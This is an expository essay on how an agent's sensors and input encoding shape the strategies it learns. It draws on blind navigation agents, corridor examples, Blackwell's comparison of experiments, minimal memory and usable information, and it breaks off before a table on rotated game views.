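# How an agent's inputs shape the way it solves a task

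## Tasks, inputs, actions and policies

A common test in navigation research puts a simulated robot down in a house it has never been in and gives it the coordinates of a point to reach. The robot has four actions: move forward 25 centimetres, turn left by 10 degrees, turn right by 10 degrees, and stop. One agent that takes this test has a depth camera, which measures the distance to whatever stands in front of it, and it arrives in 94.0% of attempts. Another has no camera and no sense of touch. It senses only its own movement, and it arrives in 95.1% of attempts, as Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) report in *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*. (The comparison is a loose one, since a different team trained the depth-camera agent, on a larger set of houses.)

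One agent can steer around a table before reaching it, while the other can detect the table only by failing to move. The two scores don't show this difference. If agents face the same task with the same actions and do equally well, do they solve it in different ways because their inputs differ, and would that tell us anything about how well they understand the task? Researchers in robotics, machine learning, neuroscience and biology all ask versions of this question, but they use words like "task" and "policy" loosely enough to cause confusion.

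### Tasks and success

An agent is anything that receives inputs and chooses actions. A task consists of an environment, a set of starting conditions, and a success criterion, which is the rule that scores an attempt. In the house, the agent succeeds if it issues the stop action within 20 centimetres of the target in at most 2,000 steps. The length of the route does not affect the score. A criterion that also rewards short routes defines a different task in the same house, and the depth-camera agent is well ahead on that task. Whether two agents are equally competent therefore depends on the criterion.

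The action space is the set of actions an agent can choose from. It is fixed when every agent in a comparison has the same one, as with the four actions above. This matters because an agent with wheels and one with legs would move differently even if they sensed the same things.

*A Mathematical Characterization of Minimally Sufficient Robot Brains* (Sakcak, Timperi and colleagues, 2023) defines success more exactly, using the history of an attempt, which is the full sequence of sensor readings and actions so far. A simple task divides all possible histories into a success set and a fail set. Examples are "reach this place", "never enter this place" and "reach this place without passing through that one". For some tasks, such as returning to a place infinitely often, no finite run can show whether the robot has succeeded.

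Success is defined by the history, which contains the agent's inputs and actions but not what it stored in between. Two agents with identical histories therefore get identical scores, whatever went on inside them.

### One turn of the loop

Sakcak and colleagues describe a robot and its world as two systems that provide input to each other. The external system, written (X, U, f), is the world, including the robot's body. The internal system, written (I, Y, φ), is whatever processes information, which they call the robot's brain. Two more functions, h and π, connect the systems.

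| Symbol | What it does | In the house |
|---|---|---|
| X | the set of possible states of the world | layout of the house, the robot's position and heading, the target |
| U | the action space | forward, left, right, stop |
| f: X × U → X | takes a state and an action and gives the next state | a forward step shifts the robot 25 cm unless something blocks it |
| h: X → Y | the sensor mapping: turns a state into a reading from the set Y | a grid of distances for one agent, position and heading for the other |
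| I | the set of internal states, or possible contents of memory | the numbers a neural network carries from step to step |
| φ: I × Y → I | combines the old memory with the new reading | the network's update of those numbers |
| π: I → U | picks an action from the updated memory | the network's output |

Write x for the current state of the world and ι (iota) for the current state of memory. One turn then goes:

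y = h(x), ι′ = φ(ι, y), u = π(ι′), x′ = f(x, u)

The primes on ι′ and x′ mean "next". Suppose the agent without a camera stands right in front of a wall, with the target somewhere behind it. The state x includes the wall, but the reading y does not, because h passes on only the agent's position, its heading and the target's coordinates. The function φ adds that reading to memory, π outputs "forward", and f determines that the wall blocks the move. At the next time step, the reading shows less movement than a forward move should produce. This is the first information the agent receives about the wall, and φ may or may not keep it in memory. With a depth camera, y includes the wall from the first time step, so π can output a turn immediately.

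Real sensors and motors are noisy, so the framework gives h and f an extra argument for the disturbance without changing the loop.

The two agents share X, U and f but differ in h. The agent without a camera receives seven numbers at each step, while the other receives a grid of distances, so the φ that works for one cannot accept the other's input. One therefore can't check whether the two agents have the same policy by giving both the same reading and comparing their outputs, and needs another basis for comparison.

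In the notation above, "policy" refers to π alone, which takes only memory as input. Machine-learning researchers usually use the word for φ and π together, meaning the rule that maps an agent's inputs and memory to actions. This wider meaning is more useful when comparing trained networks, because training shapes the memory and the choice of action at the same time.

### Representations and strategies

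An agent sometimes needs to keep very little in I, as in an example from Sakcak and colleagues. Gates divide a ring-shaped room into regions. Each gate is red or green, and every region borders exactly one of each. A robot can detect the colour of a gate as it crosses it. The robot has two actions: bounce around the region until it passes through the green gate, or bounce around until it passes through the red one. Its task is to keep going round the ring in one direction.

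The robot can solve the task by alternating between red and green gates. If it entered a region through the red gate, it leaves through the green one, and vice versa. A region's two gates are at opposite ends, so the robot never doubles back. This takes three internal states: no gate crossed yet, last gate red, and last gate green. The robot doesn't store a map, an estimate of its position, or whether it is going clockwise.

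"Last gate red" is a representation, meaning an internal state that carries information about the world and that the agent uses to choose actions. A number in memory that correlates with the room's temperature is not a representation in this sense if π ignores it.

Now imagine a second robot with the same two actions, plus a position sensor and a stored map of the gates. At each step it looks up which gate lies clockwise and picks the action for that colour. An observer might be unable to tell it from a colour-alternating robot that happened to set off clockwise, but the two have different strategies. A strategy is the pattern of sensing, remembering and acting by which a policy succeeds. It is coarser than a policy, so two colour-alternating robots that bounce off the walls at slightly different angles have slightly different policies but the same strategy.

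### How training produces a policy

Reinforcement learning produced the policy of the agent without a camera. As with the other agents in the house, nobody wrote its φ and π by hand. In reinforcement learning, an agent starts with more or less arbitrary behaviour, and a reward function scores the results of its actions. Over a very large number of attempts, a learning algorithm adjusts the network's parameters to make actions that led to more reward more probable. Wijmans and colleagues rewarded progress towards the target and arrival at it. They used a general-purpose network with a memory (an LSTM, or "long short-term memory") and built in nothing for mapping or planning.

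Reward and success criterion are separate things, incidentally, and the two can come apart. The reward steers training. The criterion scores the finished agent.

Imitation is the other common method. A teacher, either a person or another program, performs the task, and the recordings provide pairs of inputs and actions. The learner adjusts its parameters to predict the teacher's action from its own input. The simplest version, behavioural cloning, is ordinary supervised learning, like training a network to label photographs. The learner is scored only on how well it matches the teacher's actions, in the hope that it will also reach the target.

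Neither method specifies a strategy. In much of robotics, the designer fixes the memory in advance (say, an estimate of the robot's position on a map) and then looks for a π that works with it. Sakcak and colleagues treat the search for φ and π together as a separate problem, and a network with a trainable memory faces roughly that problem. It has to learn both what to remember and what to do, using only the information that h provides.

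### Where the idea comes from

The idea that an animal's senses define the world it deals with predates robots. Jakob von Uexküll (1864–1944), an Estonian-German biologist, called this world the animal's *Umwelt*, the ordinary German word for "environment". He divided it into the *Merkwelt*, everything the animal perceives, and the *Wirkwelt*, everything it does or brings about. *A Foray into the Worlds of Animals and Humans* (von Uexküll, 1934) describes an animal's Umwelt as "only a piece cut out of its surroundings".

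The book opens with the life of the tick. The details here come from an older translation, *A Stroll Through the Worlds of Animals and Men* (1934). The female tick has no eyes, but her skin is sensitive to light, which guides her up to the tip of a twig, where she waits. She lets go when she senses butyric acid, which the skin glands of all mammals give off. If she lands on something warm, she looks for a hairless spot and burrows in. If she lands on something cold, she has missed, and she climbs back up. Experimenters offered ticks artificial membranes with fluids other than blood behind them and found that a tick will drink anything at the right temperature. She needs blood but responds to warmth, and her behavior in normal surroundings doesn't reveal this because the two go together there.

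The same book includes a figure by its illustrator, Kriszat, titled *Environment and Umwelt of the honey bee* (1934). Bees cannot see red but can see ultraviolet light, so a flower can have markings that guide bees but that humans cannot see. *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* (Bosch, Sommers and colleagues, 2026) uses the same example and extends the term "Umwelt" to artificial neural networks.

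Roboticists took up the vocabulary in the 1980s and 1990s. *On the epigenesis of meaning in robots and organisms* (Ziemke, 2002) quotes one of them, Rodney Brooks, who wrote in 1991 that each kind of robot, with its own nonhuman sensors, will have its own Merkwelt. Brooks has since explained that he prefers that word to Umwelt because it refers to what a creature can sense and not to the creature itself, so one can use it without getting into questions about consciousness.

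The worry is fair, since von Uexküll would probably have disliked this application of his ideas. He insisted that an animal is a subject, not a machine, and used the tick to make that point. The semiotician Winfried Nöth listed several respects in which robots do have an Umwelt, including that their sensors reach only part of their surroundings and that they process stimuli selectively. He still concluded that a robot's goals are those of the engineer who designed it and the user who switches it on. Ziemke reaches a similar conclusion on the grounds that living bodies build and maintain themselves and robots do not. An argument about inputs and strategies does not depend on resolving this dispute, because it uses only von Uexküll's concept of the Merkwelt, which is close to what h describes.

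### The argument in five premises

The case for saying that inputs shape how an agent solves a task, and that this bears on understanding, runs as follows.

1. An agent can act only on differences that its inputs and memory preserve.
2. Most success criteria are met by many policies.
3. Which of these policies training finds depends on what the inputs contain and how they are encoded.
4. So equally competent agents with different inputs will often use different strategies.
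5. How a task is solved is part of what it is to understand it, so equal scores do not show equal understanding.

Premise 1 is close to a theorem. If an agent starts with the same memory in two states of the world, and h gives the same reading in both at every turn, then φ always produces the same memory in both and π the same action. So if the agent behaves differently in the two cases, some earlier reading must have differed. For a policy that picks actions partly by chance, the same holds of the action probabilities. The premise doesn't settle how much a good memory can make up for a poor sensor, but the agent that crosses houses without a camera suggests it can make up for a lot.

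Sakcak and colleagues note that several combinations of memory and policy may solve the same problem, and the ring of gates is an example. The word "most" makes premise 2 a stronger claim, and whether it holds depends on how strict the criterion is. If the criterion requires the shortest route and the house has only one, the agent has no choice of route, but the criterion still doesn't determine what the agent remembers along the way.

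The argument depends mostly on premise 3, which only experiments can settle. The premise makes one claim about the content of inputs and another about their encoding, and these need different evidence. Changing the content, for example by adding a camera, changes which policies are possible, but changing the encoding doesn't necessarily do so. Suppose one agent gets a position as coordinates and another gets the same position as a picture, with exactly one picture for each pair of coordinates. Every policy available to the first agent then has a counterpart for the second that takes the same actions in the same situations. Any effect of input format has to come from learning, because some policies are easier to learn from one encoding than from the other.

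The "so" in premise 4 is not a strict deduction, because inputs could influence training and still lead to similar strategies. This could happen if good solutions are similar enough that every capable learner converges on them. Some researchers believe that something like this happens with representations, a position that Bosch and colleagues call Universality and reject. If those researchers are right, the argument fails at this step, at least for very capable systems.

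No measurement of a navigation agent could establish the last premise, unlike the first four. Someone who thinks that understanding a task means nothing more than succeeding at it reliably, over a wide enough range of conditions, can accept the first four as facts about engineering without accepting the last. The conclusion is only that equal scores don't show equal understanding. The two agents may still understand the task equally well, or neither may understand it at all.

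## What a sensor lets an agent distinguish

According to Premise 1, an agent can use only the differences that its inputs and memory preserve. A single reading often preserves few, but an agent that can move and remember may not need many.

### Readings as groups of states

Several states of the world can produce the same sensor reading. In the notation of *Visibility-Inspired Models of Touch Sensors for Navigation* (2022), X is the set of states, h maps each state to its reading, and h⁻¹(y) = {x ∈ X : h(x) = y} is the set of states that produce the reading y. Each state produces exactly one reading, so these sets divide X into non-overlapping parts, a partition written Π(h). For instance, a thermometer that rounds to whole degrees partitions the possible temperatures into bands one degree wide.

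Aliasing means that two different states of the world produce the same sensor reading. Nearly every sensor aliases some states, usually without harm. For example, a thermometer that can't distinguish 4.1 degrees from 4.3 is precise enough for someone deciding whether to wear a coat. Aliasing causes trouble when two states share a reading but require different actions.

Partitions also let us compare sensors. If every group in Π(h₁) lies inside a single group of Π(h₂), then h₁ is the finer sensor (its partition is a "refinement" of the other), and some function g turns its readings into the coarser ones, so that h₂(x) = g(h₁(x)). The finer sensor can simulate the coarser one, as a thermometer can simulate a frost alarm. Two sensors with the same partition can simulate each other and count as equivalent, even if one reports in metres and the other in feet. The difference in encoding may still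 make one easier to learn from. Many pairs of sensors, such as a compass and a thermometer, are not comparable because each separates states that the other aliases.

A noisy sensor can give different readings in the same state, so the groups of states that can produce each reading overlap. *Abstractions for computing all robotic sensors* (2020) treats a noisy sensor as a collection of these overlapping groups and measures its precision by how many states could produce a single reading.

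### Three sensors in one corridor

An agent starts in a corridor of seven cells, numbered 0 to 6 from left to right, and is equally likely to start in any of them. It can move one cell left, move one cell right, or take the stop action, and it succeeds if it takes the stop action in cell 3. Moving into an end wall leaves it where it is.

Suppose the agent has a position sensor that gives its cell number. Every group then contains a single cell, so there is no aliasing. The agent goes right from cells 0, 1 and 2, goes left from cells 4, 5 and 6, and stops in cell 3. Starting from cells 0 through 6, it takes 3, 2, 1, 0, 1, 2 and 3 moves, an average of 12/7, or about 1.7. The current reading always determines the action, so the agent needs no memory and one internal state is enough. The sensor is finer than this policy requires, because three readings, for "left of the goal", "at the goal" and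 "right of the goal", would support the same moves.

If we replace the position sensor with one that fires only in cell 0, the partition has two groups, {0} and {1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6}. Cells 1 and 5 are aliased, although the direct route to the goal goes right from cell 1 and left from cell 5. An agent without memory can't succeed reliably with this sensor. It would have to stop in cell 3 at least some of the time, and since cells 1 to 6 all give the same reading, it would sometimes stop in the others too.

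With memory, the agent can go left until the sensor fires, take three steps right, and stop. From cell s this takes s + 3 moves, and s averages 3, so the mean is 6 moves. The agent needs four internal states to record whether it is still looking for the end or has taken one, two or three steps right.

Sakcak and colleagues give a rule that shows how the ambiguity disappears. Take the set of states the agent might be in, apply the action to each of them, and keep only those that fit the new reading:

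Xₖ₊₁ = X̂(Xₖ, uₖ) ∩ h⁻¹(yₖ₊₁)

Here X̂(Xₖ, uₖ) is the set of states reached by taking action uₖ from the states in Xₖ. Suppose the agent starts in cell 2. The sensor does not fire, which leaves {1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6} as the possible cells. A left move changes this set to {0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5}, and the sensor again does not fire, which removes cell 0. Another left move gives {0, 1, 2, 3, 4}. The sensor then fires, which leaves only cell 0.

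Sakcak and colleagues apply the rule to a robot in an L-shaped corridor whose two arms have unknown lengths. The robot starts at a known end, and its only sensor detects whether something blocked its last move. It goes right until something blocks it, then up until something blocks it again. The two step counts give the robot its position and the dimensions of the corridor.

An agent in the seven-cell corridor can reach the goal even without a sensor. All seven cells then form a single group, but going left six times, right three times and stopping works from every start, because six left moves always end in cell 0. This takes nine moves and ten internal states, one for each move and one for the stop. No fixed sequence is shorter. If two copies of the agent start at opposite ends of the corridor and make the same moves, they are six cells apart, and only a push against a wall brings them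 closer, by one cell per push. Both must end at the goal, so six pushes are necessary. The last push leaves both copies at a wall, three cells from the goal, so they need at least three more moves.

| Sensor | Groups of cells | Policy | Mean moves | Internal states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 7 | straight to cell 3 | 12/7 | 1 |
| Fires in cell 0 | 2 | left until it fires, then three right | 6 | 4 |
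| None | 1 | six left, then three right | 9 | 10 |

(The last column counts what the agent carries from one reading to the next. In the loop described earlier, π takes only the updated memory as input, so that memory also has to determine the action. Counted that way, the numbers are 3, 5 and 10.)

All three agents arrive in every attempt, so they score the same on arrival alone. When moves are also counted, their scores differ by a factor of up to five.

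The agent without a sensor never finds out where it started. It doesn't need to, because it uses the walls to reach the same cell from all seven starting cells. Premise 1 holds for this agent, since it acts identically from every start, but it completes the task without distinguishing the states. Sakcak and colleagues cite a similar early result from 1988, in which Erdmann and Mason showed that robots can carry out certain manipulation tasks without any sensory observations.

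Memory and movement can't always make up for a sensor that gives the same reading in different places. Suppose six cells form a ring and the agent's sensor fires in two opposite cells. Every cell then gives the same reading as the cell opposite it, so two agents that start in opposite cells and make the same moves will always get the same readings. If the task is to stop in one particular cell from a random start, no policy can succeed more than half the time.

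### The same corridor with one more cell

Suppose we add a cell at the left end of the corridor and leave the goal where it is. We call the new cell −1 so that the other cells keep their numbers. The agents can start in any of the eight cells and get no further training.

The agent without a sensor now fails unless it starts in cell 6. Six left moves take it from cell 6 to cell 0, and from any other start to cell −1. Three right moves then take it to cell 3 if it started in cell 6, and to cell 2 otherwise.

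For the agent whose sensor fired in cell 0, the outcome depends on whether the sensor responds to a mark on the floor or to contact with the end wall. No attempt in the old corridor could have revealed which, because both give the same partition there. If the sensor responds to the mark, the agent still succeeds starting in any cell from 0 to 6, but it fails from cell −1, where it pushes against the wall forever and the sensor never fires. If the sensor responds to the wall, the agent turns back one cell too late and stops in cell 2 every time.

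If the position sensor measures from a fixed point, a policy of going right whenever the reading is below 3 still works in the new cell. But if the policy is a table with seven entries, it has no entry for −1, so the agent's behavior there can't be predicted. If the sensor instead counts cells from the left wall, every reading goes up by one and the agent always stops in cell 2.

A policy's robustness depends on which facts about the old corridor it relied on, so the finest sensor doesn't guarantee the most robust policy. The extra cell changed both the length of the corridor, which the agent without a sensor relied on, and the distance from the wall to the goal, which was the only fact the agent with the wall sensor relied on.

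### Comparing sources of information

The agent with the position sensor could have used either of the other two policies. It can ignore its readings and go six left and three right, or it can treat the reading 0 as "fires" and all other readings as "silent". In general, if h₁ refines h₂, an agent with h₁ can pass each reading through g and then use the φ and π of an agent with h₂. Starting from the same state, both agents choose the same action and reach the same next state, so their actions match throughout the attempt.

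For noisy sources, the corresponding result goes back to the statistician David Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*. An "experiment" in this literature is any source of readings whose probabilities depend on the state of the world. It can be written as a matrix B with a row for each state and a column for each reading, where the entry in row x and column y is the probability of getting the reading y in the state x. There are two natural ways to define what it means for a source B₁ to be at least as informative as a source B₂:

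- In every decision problem, whatever the payoffs and however likely each state is beforehand, the best policy based on B₁ does at least as well as the best policy based on B₂.
- There is a matrix R of probabilities, with rows that sum to 1, such that B₂ = B₁R. This means that someone who has only the readings from B₁ can reproduce B₂ by adding noise to them, without looking at the world again. B₂ is then a "garbling" of B₁.

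Blackwell's theorem is that these two definitions are equivalent. A source does at least as well as any garbling of it, because an agent with the source can add the noise itself and then follow any policy it could have used with the garbling. Conversely, if B₂ is not a garbling of B₁, then B₂ is better than B₁ in some decision problem. The garblings of B₁ form a convex set, so a hyperplane separates B₂ from that set, and the hyperplane's coefficients can serve as the payoffs of such a problem.

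Sherman and Stein proved the equivalence for sources with finitely many readings, and Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, gave a new proof without that restriction. Van Rooyen (2025), in *On Experiments*, therefore calls it the Blackwell-Sherman-Stein theorem. If two sensors have no noise, one is a garbling of the other exactly when its partition is coarser.

Blackwell's ordering cannot rank many pairs of noisy sensors. *New Sufficient Conditions for Lower Bounding the Optimal Policy of a POMDP* (2018) gives an example in which two sensors' readings are never more than one unit off, but one sensor is more accurate at the two ends of the scale and the other is more accurate in between. (A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a problem in which an agent acts repeatedly on incomplete readings.) A noisier source also need not be a garbling of a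 less noisy one if the noise scrambles the state before the sensor reads it, instead of scrambling the reading afterwards.

The theorem concerns a single decision, but a navigating agent makes hundreds, and each affects what it senses next. An agent with the better sensor can still imitate one with the worse sensor if the noise in one reading is independent of the noise in the next, because it can garble each reading as it arrives. *New Sufficient Conditions* uses Blackwell's ordering to compare the best achievable rewards in two sequential decision problems with different sensors. Greenshtein's *Comparison of Sequential Experiments* (1996) extended the general theory to experiments that unfold over time.

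An agent with a finer sensor can therefore use any strategy that a coarser sensor allows. If it solves a task differently from an agent with the coarser sensor, either the success criterion favoured the difference or training happened to produce it. In the corridor, a criterion that counts moves favours going straight to cell 3. If only arrival counts, touching the wall first is just as good, and whether the agent with the position sensor does so depends on its training.

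An agent with a coarser sensor cannot always imitate one with a finer sensor. Training cannot teach the agent whose sensor fires in cell 0 to go straight to the goal from every start, and a learner with a coarse sensor has the same problem when it copies a teacher with a fine one. To imitate a coarser agent, an agent with a finer sensor also needs enough memory to run the coarser agent's policy.

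More information is not always worth having. *Structural Results for Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes* (2015) describes a sensor with a low-resolution mode and a high-resolution mode, where the high-resolution mode is more accurate but carries a larger penalty for use. *Lattices of sensors reconsidered when less information is preferred* (2021) covers tasks in which more information is not always better. A robot that must clean a house without learning who lives there would have such a task.

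### How little an agent can remember

Memories can be compared in much the same way as sensors. The most complete memory is the full history. Sakcak and colleagues treat every smaller memory as a way of grouping histories, in which the agent keeps track of the group and forgets the rest. Write κ(η) for the group that contains the history η. The grouping is "sufficient" if the current group, the next action and the next reading always determine the next group:

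if κ(η) = κ(η′), then κ(η, u, y) = κ(η′, u, y) for every action u and reading y

where (η, u, y) is the history η with one more action and reading at the end. Without this property, the agent would need parts of the history that it has already thrown away.

In a second version of the ring of red and green gates, an observer receives only the colours of the gates the robot crosses and has to report whether the robot has kept going in one direction. The observer needs four memory states: no gate crossed yet, last gate red, last gate green, and already turned back. Two states, "yes so far" and "no", are not enough, because the answer is "yes so far" after both red–green and red–green–red. If the next gate is green, the robot has turned back in the first case but not in the second.

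Sakcak, Weinstein and LaValle (2022), in *The Limits of Learning and Planning*, call a system "minimal sufficient" if removing anything from it makes the task unsolvable. For an observer like this one, the distinctions it has to report determine a unique minimal memory, which is the coarsest sufficient grouping that preserves them, apart from the names of the groups. This assumes that the update is deterministic and defined for every history, action and reading.

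An agent that has to act is in a different position. Suppose a sensor fires in cell 3 and nowhere else. The agent then always knows whether it has arrived, but that doesn't tell it which way to go. It needs a policy as well as a record of success, and the minimal memory depends on which policy it uses. Sakcak and colleagues therefore define minimality for an acting agent relative to its policy. (Fixing a policy also rules out many histories. A designer who is free to ignore those may find more than one smallest memory even for a single policy.)

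In the corridor, for example, two agents with the same position sensor and the same actions can both always succeed but need different amounts of memory. An agent that goes straight to cell 3 needs only one internal state, which means it doesn't have to remember anything about its past. An agent that always touches the left wall first needs two, "on the way out" and "on the way back", because its action in cells 1 to 3 depends on whether it has touched the wall yet.

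There can also be a trade-off between memory and speed. With the sensor that fires in cell 0, an agent can improve on the policy above by counting its left moves. If the sensor has not fired after five left moves, the agent must have started in cell 6 and now be in cell 1, two steps from the goal. Turning back there reduces the mean number of moves from 6 to 40/7, or about 5.7, but requires eight internal states instead of four. So competent agents with the same sensor can differ in what they remember. With the position sensor, though, only the direct policy takes the fewest moves.

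### Catching a ball

Researchers have long disagreed about how people catch a ball in flight. On one account, the catcher uses an internal model of the ball's flight to predict where it will land, and runs there. On another, the catcher follows a rule of thumb that requires no prediction, such as running at a speed that keeps the angle of gaze constant. In *Catching heuristics are optimal control policies*, Belousov, Neumann and colleagues (2016) simulated a catcher to find out when each strategy works better.

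At every time step, the simulated catcher makes a plan that minimises the expected value of a combination of its final distance from the ball, its uncertainty along the way, and its effort. It carries out the first action, takes a new reading and plans again. Readings of the ball's position arrive late, and they become less accurate as the ball moves away from the centre of the catcher's gaze. Since running backwards is slower than forwards, the catcher sometimes has to choose between watching the ball and reaching it in time.

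Belousov and colleagues simulated an experiment originally done with people, in which a ball flew 15 metres in 3 seconds and the catcher started about 6 metres from where it would land. The simulated catcher watched the ball throughout. Nobody had programmed any rule of thumb into it, but its path fitted four published ones about as closely as human paths do. Then they sent the ball over the catcher's head, too far away to reach by running backwards. The catcher turned away, sprinted, and looked round again once it was close, and the rules of thumb did not fit this path.

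The next experiments kept the long throw but varied the catcher's reaction delay and the unpredictability of the ball's flight. With a long delay and a predictable flight, the catcher ran at full speed to the predicted landing point. With a less predictable flight, it turned to look at the ball several times on the way. When both the delay and the unpredictability were high, it missed the ball.

The delay is a property of the input. A catcher with fast reactions could imitate one with slow reactions by delaying each reading, but under the cost function it has a reason not to. Here different inputs lead to different strategies, even for agents that plan well and have the same actions and criterion. Only part of this experiment is about inputs, however, because the unpredictability of the flight is a property of the world, and changing it changes the task.

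Despite the word "optimal" in the title, Belousov and colleagues acknowledge that their planner's policies are suboptimal, because the planner assumes that future readings will take their most likely values and looks only a limited time ahead. The simulated catcher computes predictions at every step, even when its path fits a rule of thumb. The match with human paths therefore shows that people run roughly as a good planner would, but not that they plan.

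### Can a robot do without external sensors?

Weinstein, Alshammari and colleagues (2024) prove in *An Internal Model Principle For Robots* that a robot can build an internal copy of its surroundings without any "external" sensor. If such a robot can form a complete model, differences in sensors seem unlikely to explain much about how agents solve tasks.

The robot in the proof tries out sequences of actions and groups them so that the current group always predicts the next reading. It uses as few groups as it can, so the result is a minimal sufficient memory for predicting readings. Weinstein and colleagues show that the groups match the states of the world one to one, with actions leading from group to group exactly as they lead from state to state, if three conditions hold:

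- The robot can get from every state to every other state.
- No action takes two different states to a third state that differs from both. Two states may merge only if one of them is where they end up, as happens at a wall.
- At least one reading occurs in exactly one state.

The corridor with the sensor that fires in cell 0 meets all three conditions (leaving out the stop action). The agent can reach every cell. A left move takes both cell 0 and cell 1 to cell 0, but that is allowed because cell 0 is one of the two. The sensor fires in only one cell. The number of left moves before it fires is different for each cell, so an agent that predicts every reading correctly has to distinguish all seven. Weinstein and colleagues give a four-cell version of this corridor as an example, along with a robot arm that moves among obstacles and has three joints that turn in one-degree steps. The arm's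 only feedback is a click in one particular position, which is enough to make an agent that predicts it correctly distinguish all the arm's positions.

But the click is an input, because "no external sensor" means only that the robot senses nothing beyond its own body, and the third condition requires it to recognise at least one position of that body. Without the click, every reading is the same, so a single group predicts all of them and the internal model has just one state. The theorem is therefore consistent with premise 1, but it rules out the stronger claim that a crude sensor always leads to a crude internal model.

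The proof also assumes an idealised setting in which the world is deterministic, the sensor has no noise, and every sequence of actions starts from the same state. It has the robot consider all possible sequences, however long, which Weinstein and colleagues say is computationally infeasible because it means working with infinite trees. They call the assumption of perfect prediction unrealistic and the resulting match between model and world too strong for most applications.

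Even where its conditions hold, the theorem describes only what a robot would store if it had to predict every reading. An agent that only has to stop in cell 3 can do so with four internal states, without a copy of all seven cells. The robot in the proof has no policy, so its internal copy doesn't affect its actions and is not yet a representation in the sense used here. If the robot did use the copy to choose actions, its sensor would still matter, because after a random start a position sensor would let it locate itself in the copy immediately, while with a sensor that fires only in cell 0 it would usually have to travel first.

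## The same information in a different form

The position sensor in the seven-cell corridor could report the agent's cell as a single number from 0 to 6, or as seven switches of which exactly one is on (a "one-hot" encoding). Each version converts into the other without loss, so each is a garbling of the other in Blackwell's sense, and two agents that receive different versions can behave in the same ways. If training gives them different policies, the difference comes from the learner or from luck, since two training runs rarely produce the same result even with identical inputs.

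The encoding makes no difference to some learners. If a learner keeps a table with one row per reading and adjusts only the row it has just used, re-encoding the readings just relabels the rows, and the agent learns the same policy at the same speed. But in a neural network, an adjustment made after one reading also changes the output for similar readings, and the encoding determines which readings are similar. When the cell is encoded as a single number, what the network learns in cell 2 carries over to cells 1 and 3. Much less carries over with switches, because each cell has its own input line.

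This can matter a lot when we add cell −1 to the corridor. Suppose both networks went straight to the goal in the old corridor, and the sensor measures from a fixed point. The network that receives a number will probably go right from the new cell, because −1 is on the same side of 3 as 0, 1 and 2. The other network needs an eighth switch, which was never on during training, so training never adjusted its weights.

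### Usable information

Shannon's mutual information, I(X; Y), is the standard measure of how much knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y. It is the same for any two lossless encodings of X, so it doesn't capture this kind of difference. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, point out that the measure assumes an observer with unlimited computing power. Encrypted messages have high mutual information with the sender's plans, but they don't help an eavesdropper who can't decrypt them.

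Their alternative restricts the observer to a set of predictors, written 𝒱. A predictor f takes a reading x, or no reading at all (∅), and returns a probability for each possible value of Y. Usable information is then defined in two steps:

H𝒱(Y|X) = inf E[−log₂ f[x](y)], with the infimum over all f in 𝒱

I𝒱(X → Y) = H𝒱(Y|∅) − H𝒱(Y|X)

The quantity −log₂ f[x](y) is a penalty for surprise. It is 0 bits if the predictor was certain of the right answer and 1 bit if it gave that answer a probability of one half. H𝒱(Y|X) is the lowest average penalty that predictors in 𝒱 can reach or approach using X, and I𝒱 is how much access to X lowers this penalty. If 𝒱 contains every possible predictor, I𝒱 equals Shannon's mutual information. Xu and colleagues also require that the observer can always ignore X, so I𝒱 is never negative.

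For example, an agent might be in a room, facing north or south, with a door to its west or east. All four combinations are equally likely, and the agent has to turn towards the door. It always receives the direction it is facing and the door's position, given either on a map or relative to its own body.

| Facing | Door on the map | Door relative to the agent | Correct turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| north | west | left | left |
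| north | east | right | right |
| south | west | right | right |
| south | east | left | left |

Anyone who knows which direction the agent is facing can work out either description of the door from the other. Both inputs have 1 bit of Shannon information about the correct turn. Let 𝒱 contain only logistic regressions, which multiply each input by a weight, add up the results and convert the sum to a probability. When the input is the door's position relative to the agent, a large weight on that position predicts the turn almost perfectly, so the usable information is 1 bit. The map has 0 bits of usable information because no choice of weights does better on average than guessing. A door in the east means "right" when the agent faces north and "left" when it faces south, but in a weighted sum it always pushes the prediction toward the same turn.

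We could close this gap either by enlarging 𝒱 to include small networks with a hidden layer, which can combine the two inputs, or by converting the map into the agent's own frame before the predictor gets it. Processing a reading never increases its Shannon information, but it can increase its usable information, which is how Xu and colleagues explain why it makes sense for a network to compute new features from raw pixels. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes that a network's internal state can also carry a lot of information about Y in a form so nonlinear that whatever comes next can use little of it.

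### Why a learner may pass over what it could use

Usable information depends on the best predictor in 𝒱, which training may never find. Hüyük, Koblitz and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Recognition and Decision Regrets in Image-Based Reinforcement Learning*, split an agent's shortfall into two parts. In the notation used here, with V(φ, π) for the expected reward (discounted so that later rewards count less), an agent whose training produced φ₀ and π₀ has

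recognition regret = max V(φ, π) − max V(φ₀, π)

decision regret = max V(φ₀, π) − V(φ₀, π₀)

where each maximum runs over every φ or π without a subscript. Recognition regret is the reward that no choice of actions can recover, because φ₀ has already lost what the agent needed. Decision regret is what π₀ wastes after that. A lossless re-encoding leaves max V(φ, π) unchanged and can affect only the φ₀ and π₀ that training produces.

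Hüyük and colleagues describe two ways agents that learn from images go wrong in new surroundings, even though the images contain the right features. A driving agent whose internal state includes the make of every car may fail to treat a new model as just another car. It has kept too much detail, which shows up mainly as decision regret. A robot that has learned to turn at certain landmarks, without identifying the obstacles themselves, has kept too little information, and its recognition regret is high on a course without those landmarks.

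The features an agent learns to use depend partly on how easy they are to extract. If a landmark predicts which way to turn as well as the obstacle does, and takes less computation to detect, the agent can use it without losing any training reward.

The effect of an input's form also depends on the network's architecture. A convolutional network, the usual kind for images, applies the same small filters at every position, so it combines neighbouring pixels first. Scrambling the pixels the same way in every image loses no information, but neighbouring pixels no longer come from the same part of the original, and the network loses most of its advantage. A network that connects every input to every unit in its first layer doesn't rely on the pixels' arrangement, so it learns just as well from the scrambled images.

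### A map that moves with the agent

Ye, Khalifa and colleagues (2020), in *Rotation, Translation, and Cropping for Zero-Shot Generalization*, trained agents on simple arcade games seen from above. Normally the map stays still and a small figure, the avatar, moves around it. The researchers tried centring the picture on the avatar, turning it so that the avatar always faces up, and cropping it to the avatar's immediate surroundings. They trained three agents for each combination of these changes until performance stopped improving, then tested them on new levels of the same game. The table gives average win rates in training levels and in new ones.

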